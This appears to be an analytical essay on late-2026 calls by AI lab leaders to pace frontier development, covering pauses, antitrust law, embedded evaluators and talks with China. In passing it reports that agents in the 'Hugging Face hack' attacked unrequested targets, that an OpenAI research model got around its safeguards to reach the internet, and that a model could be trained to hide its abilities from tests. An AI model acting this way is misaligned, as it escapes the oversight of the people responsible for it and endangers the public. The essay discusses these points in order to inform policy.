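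On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later, Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

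The four men posted individual opinions, not an agreement, and Mark Zuckerberg was not among them. Berkowitz wondered whether the four would even agree on what "slow" meant.

Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private may have spared OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it still needed funding. By the end of September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

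### What Amodei proposes

Amodei used to think that slowing AI down made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face hack, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

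His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, mainly China's.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and that OpenAI has made the same commitment. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

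Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. But he also writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he says that American labs are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. Democracies acting alone could therefore gain a year at most. To gain two, they would need China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because export controls held it back, and Amodei wants to try both.

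His second essay outlines a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic is also trying out a small limit on its own pace. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

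This rule would matter more as self-improvement got faster. Suppose that each model helps to build the next one, and that building it takes T days. With the wait, it takes T + 14 days, so the pace falls by at most 14 / (T + 14):

| Days to build the next model | Largest possible slowdown |
|---|---|
| 90 | 13% |
| 30 | 32% |
| 7 | 67% |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

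### Replies from Washington and from critics

On 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it, such as rules too expensive for small rivals to follow.

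The charge is plausible for some of Amodei's proposals. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford audits and evaluators, but they could be a burden for a new one. The charge is less plausible for a speed limit on the frontier, which would restrain the leaders while other companies caught up. A limit could still make the leaders richer, because two companies in a spending race can both earn more if they agree to spend less. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell a sincere safety agreement from a cartel.

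Trump dismissed concerns about AI as exaggerated and blamed them on "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September, he brought technology executives to the White House to announce an accord on "super intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Under the one-page text, each company should have four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is in practice voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

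Basu sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centres the same day (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". OpenAI signed midway through an 11-day pause in training its most capable models and presented a new range of products the same day.

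Other critics thought Anthropic was the problem. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

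A lab can call for a joint slowdown and keep racing without being insincere. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose a lab thinks rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if the lab does it and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake. But if a joint slowdown raised the chance to 90%, the lab would have good reason to campaign for one while it kept racing. The weak point in this argument is the 80% estimate, because a lab is a poor judge of its own carefulness.

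Amodei's defence is that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI made the same commitment to embedded evaluators as Anthropic, and the White House accord called for something similar, which gives his argument some support.

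Evaluators are cheap compared with a slower training schedule, so a harder test of Amodei's theory is whether rivals will copy something expensive. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes being ahead a bad bargain, since Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence and its own safety practices are still "woefully inadequate".

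### What the labs have paused

Only OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed pauses or delays between August and early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) give the dates of OpenAI's pauses.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | When | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | A short delay to part of its training |
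| OpenAI | Its stock-market listing | Until at least 2027 | None directly |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A delay of up to 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January | A delay of at least six weeks to that model |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | In force on 30 November | None directly |

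OpenAI's September pause came after a research model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. It was more like a factory closing after an accident than a company slowing down to let safety research catch up. Because of the pause, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. So stopping isn't technically difficult for a lab that wants to.

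Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January is a clearer example of pacing. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei confirmed the delay and wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He wanted time to make the new model better aligned and to improve the security around its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

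Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of 100 people is harder to explain as part of the normal training cycle, and an embedded evaluator could compare the delay with Anthropic's earlier plans.

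In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". At the usual rate of progress, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. The delay is small for the world but could be large for Anthropic, because OpenAI took only eight days to roughly match Fable 5.2.

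Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. In September, Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the stock market gives labs a strong reason not to slow down, and AI shares had fallen after the calls for a slower pace. But four days after Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares were still well above their offer price. They may have risen for other reasons, such as OpenAI's troubles, and a six-month delay might have worried investors much more.

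### Slower development or later release?

A lab can delay a model's release without slowing its development. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. If the company used a finished but unreleased model to write code and run experiments, its next model could arrive just as soon, and the public would know less about what AI could do.

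Delaying a release also prevents strangers from misusing the model and rivals from copying it through distillation. It costs the lab revenue, which could slow its later spending. But to slow frontier progress directly, a lab has to start training later, train with less compute or keep its best model out of its own research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to do the last of these.

A slowdown also takes time to show up in model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within ten weeks of the September endorsements, but the labs had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence of broken promises. The effect of Anthropic's delay won't be visible until its next generation of models comes out, perhaps well into 2027.

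Spending plans are also a weak test of whether labs will slow down. Amazon and Alphabet said in late October that they would spend more in 2027, but a lab can slow its training and use its chips to serve customers or do safety research instead. Still, a lab with plenty of chips can speed up again quickly, and it has a financial reason to because it has to pay for them.

The best evidence on speed is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, published on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

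Most of that period came before the September endorsements, so the finding doesn't show that the labs ignored them. It does make six weeks look more valuable, because at seven times the old rate, six weeks of work reduces the loss by as much as 42 weeks used to. A six-week delay therefore holds off more progress that safety researchers would have to catch up with, but a lab that delays alone also falls behind faster.

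### Why a private agreement could be illegal

An agreement between AI companies to train fewer models could be illegal, as an agreement to raise prices would be. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without considering whether it did any good. Executives who make such an agreement can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

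Concern for safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge could reject a similar argument from OpenAI and Anthropic if they promised each other not to train larger models before June.

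Competition law lets any lab slow down on its own and say so publicly. Courts are also more tolerant of joint safety standards than of joint limits on the pace of development, because they weigh the standards' benefits against the harm to competition. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes are therefore much easier to arrange than his proposed limits on the rate of progress. He writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

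Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a way around the problem. Its two firms pace themselves without a contract, each holding back as long as the other does. American law generally allows companies to respond to each other this way if they haven't agreed to do so, but they couldn't safely discuss the terms. If OpenAI released a model that it considered a minor update and Anthropic considered a breach, both might start racing again over a misunderstanding.

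The government could remove most of the legal risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, although customers could still sue. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. It could also impose the same limit on every lab, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary.

Congress hasn't done either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have followed Trump, who dismisses calls for regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the accord's announcement that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Democrats take control of both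 houses in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### What an inspector would have to check

Even a legal agreement would be fragile if the labs couldn't tell who was keeping to it. They would first have to decide what to limit, and each option leaves a different way to cheat:

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector needs | How a lab could get around it |
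|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | Records of what the chips are doing | Better training methods, or training disguised as other work |
| Scores on capability tests | Access to the newest internal models | Avoiding the tests, or training a model to hide its abilities |
| Time before a model joins AI research | The date training ended and a log of who uses the model | Many small updates that each seem too minor to count |

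A limit on compute would not cover progress from better methods, though it looks like the simplest limit. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, would have predicted slower improvement in 2026 than actually occurred. Better methods therefore probably account for part of the speed-up, and they would have worked under a compute cap too.

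Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, favour limiting capability itself. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's second, they proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Capability is closer to what people fear, but the labs would need to agree on how to measure intelligence above the human level, and many existing tests stop being useful once models score nearly 100%.

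An embedded evaluator could help with all three kinds of limit, because someone with staff access can read the logs and talk to researchers. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have already investigated the Hugging Face hack and published a report on it. Investigating an accident is easier than supervising constantly, though, because the evaluators know what to look for.

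The strongest reason to have evaluators is that Anthropic and OpenAI both have better models than the ones they sell, so neither can judge the other's pace from its releases. An evaluator could report only whether a lab had kept to the limit, without revealing how capable its models were. That would avoid telling rivals how close the race was, which can make teams less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It would also keep the labs from sharing commercial secrets, which competition law also discourages.

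Supervision works only at labs that accept it. Thousands of employees could report a violation at a large lab, but a new company might refuse to admit evaluators. Members of a voluntary agreement would then have to tolerate an unsupervised rival or give up.

### Paris and Beijing

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the broadest international text of the autumn. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day it signed, which did not violate the text.

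The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a lab that learned quickly about an accident like the Hugging Face hack could check its own systems. But it wouldn't make anyone delay training a model.

China's government has been willing to talk about AI safety. It held official talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025, China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in his second essay.

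A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and it could work even if both were racing. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. Chinese labs may see less need to stop while they are behind and short of chips.

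Verification would also be much harder than among American labs. A Chinese company would have to admit foreign evaluators, or both governments would have to trust inspectors from a third country. Each government would suspect the inspectors of stealing secrets. Counting chips in data centres would be less intrusive but would miss better methods and small hidden projects. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs might be the easiest to check, though it would gradually become less useful as training got cheaper.

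Amodei wants to negotiate with China while restricting its access to chips, and he supports three bills in Congress that Mowshowitz lists as ways to restrain China. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead, which by Amodei's reasoning would let American labs slow down for longer. But China has little reason to accept limits on its AI from a government that is already limiting its access to chips. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but if the inspections failed after China had received the chips, American labs would have less time to respond.
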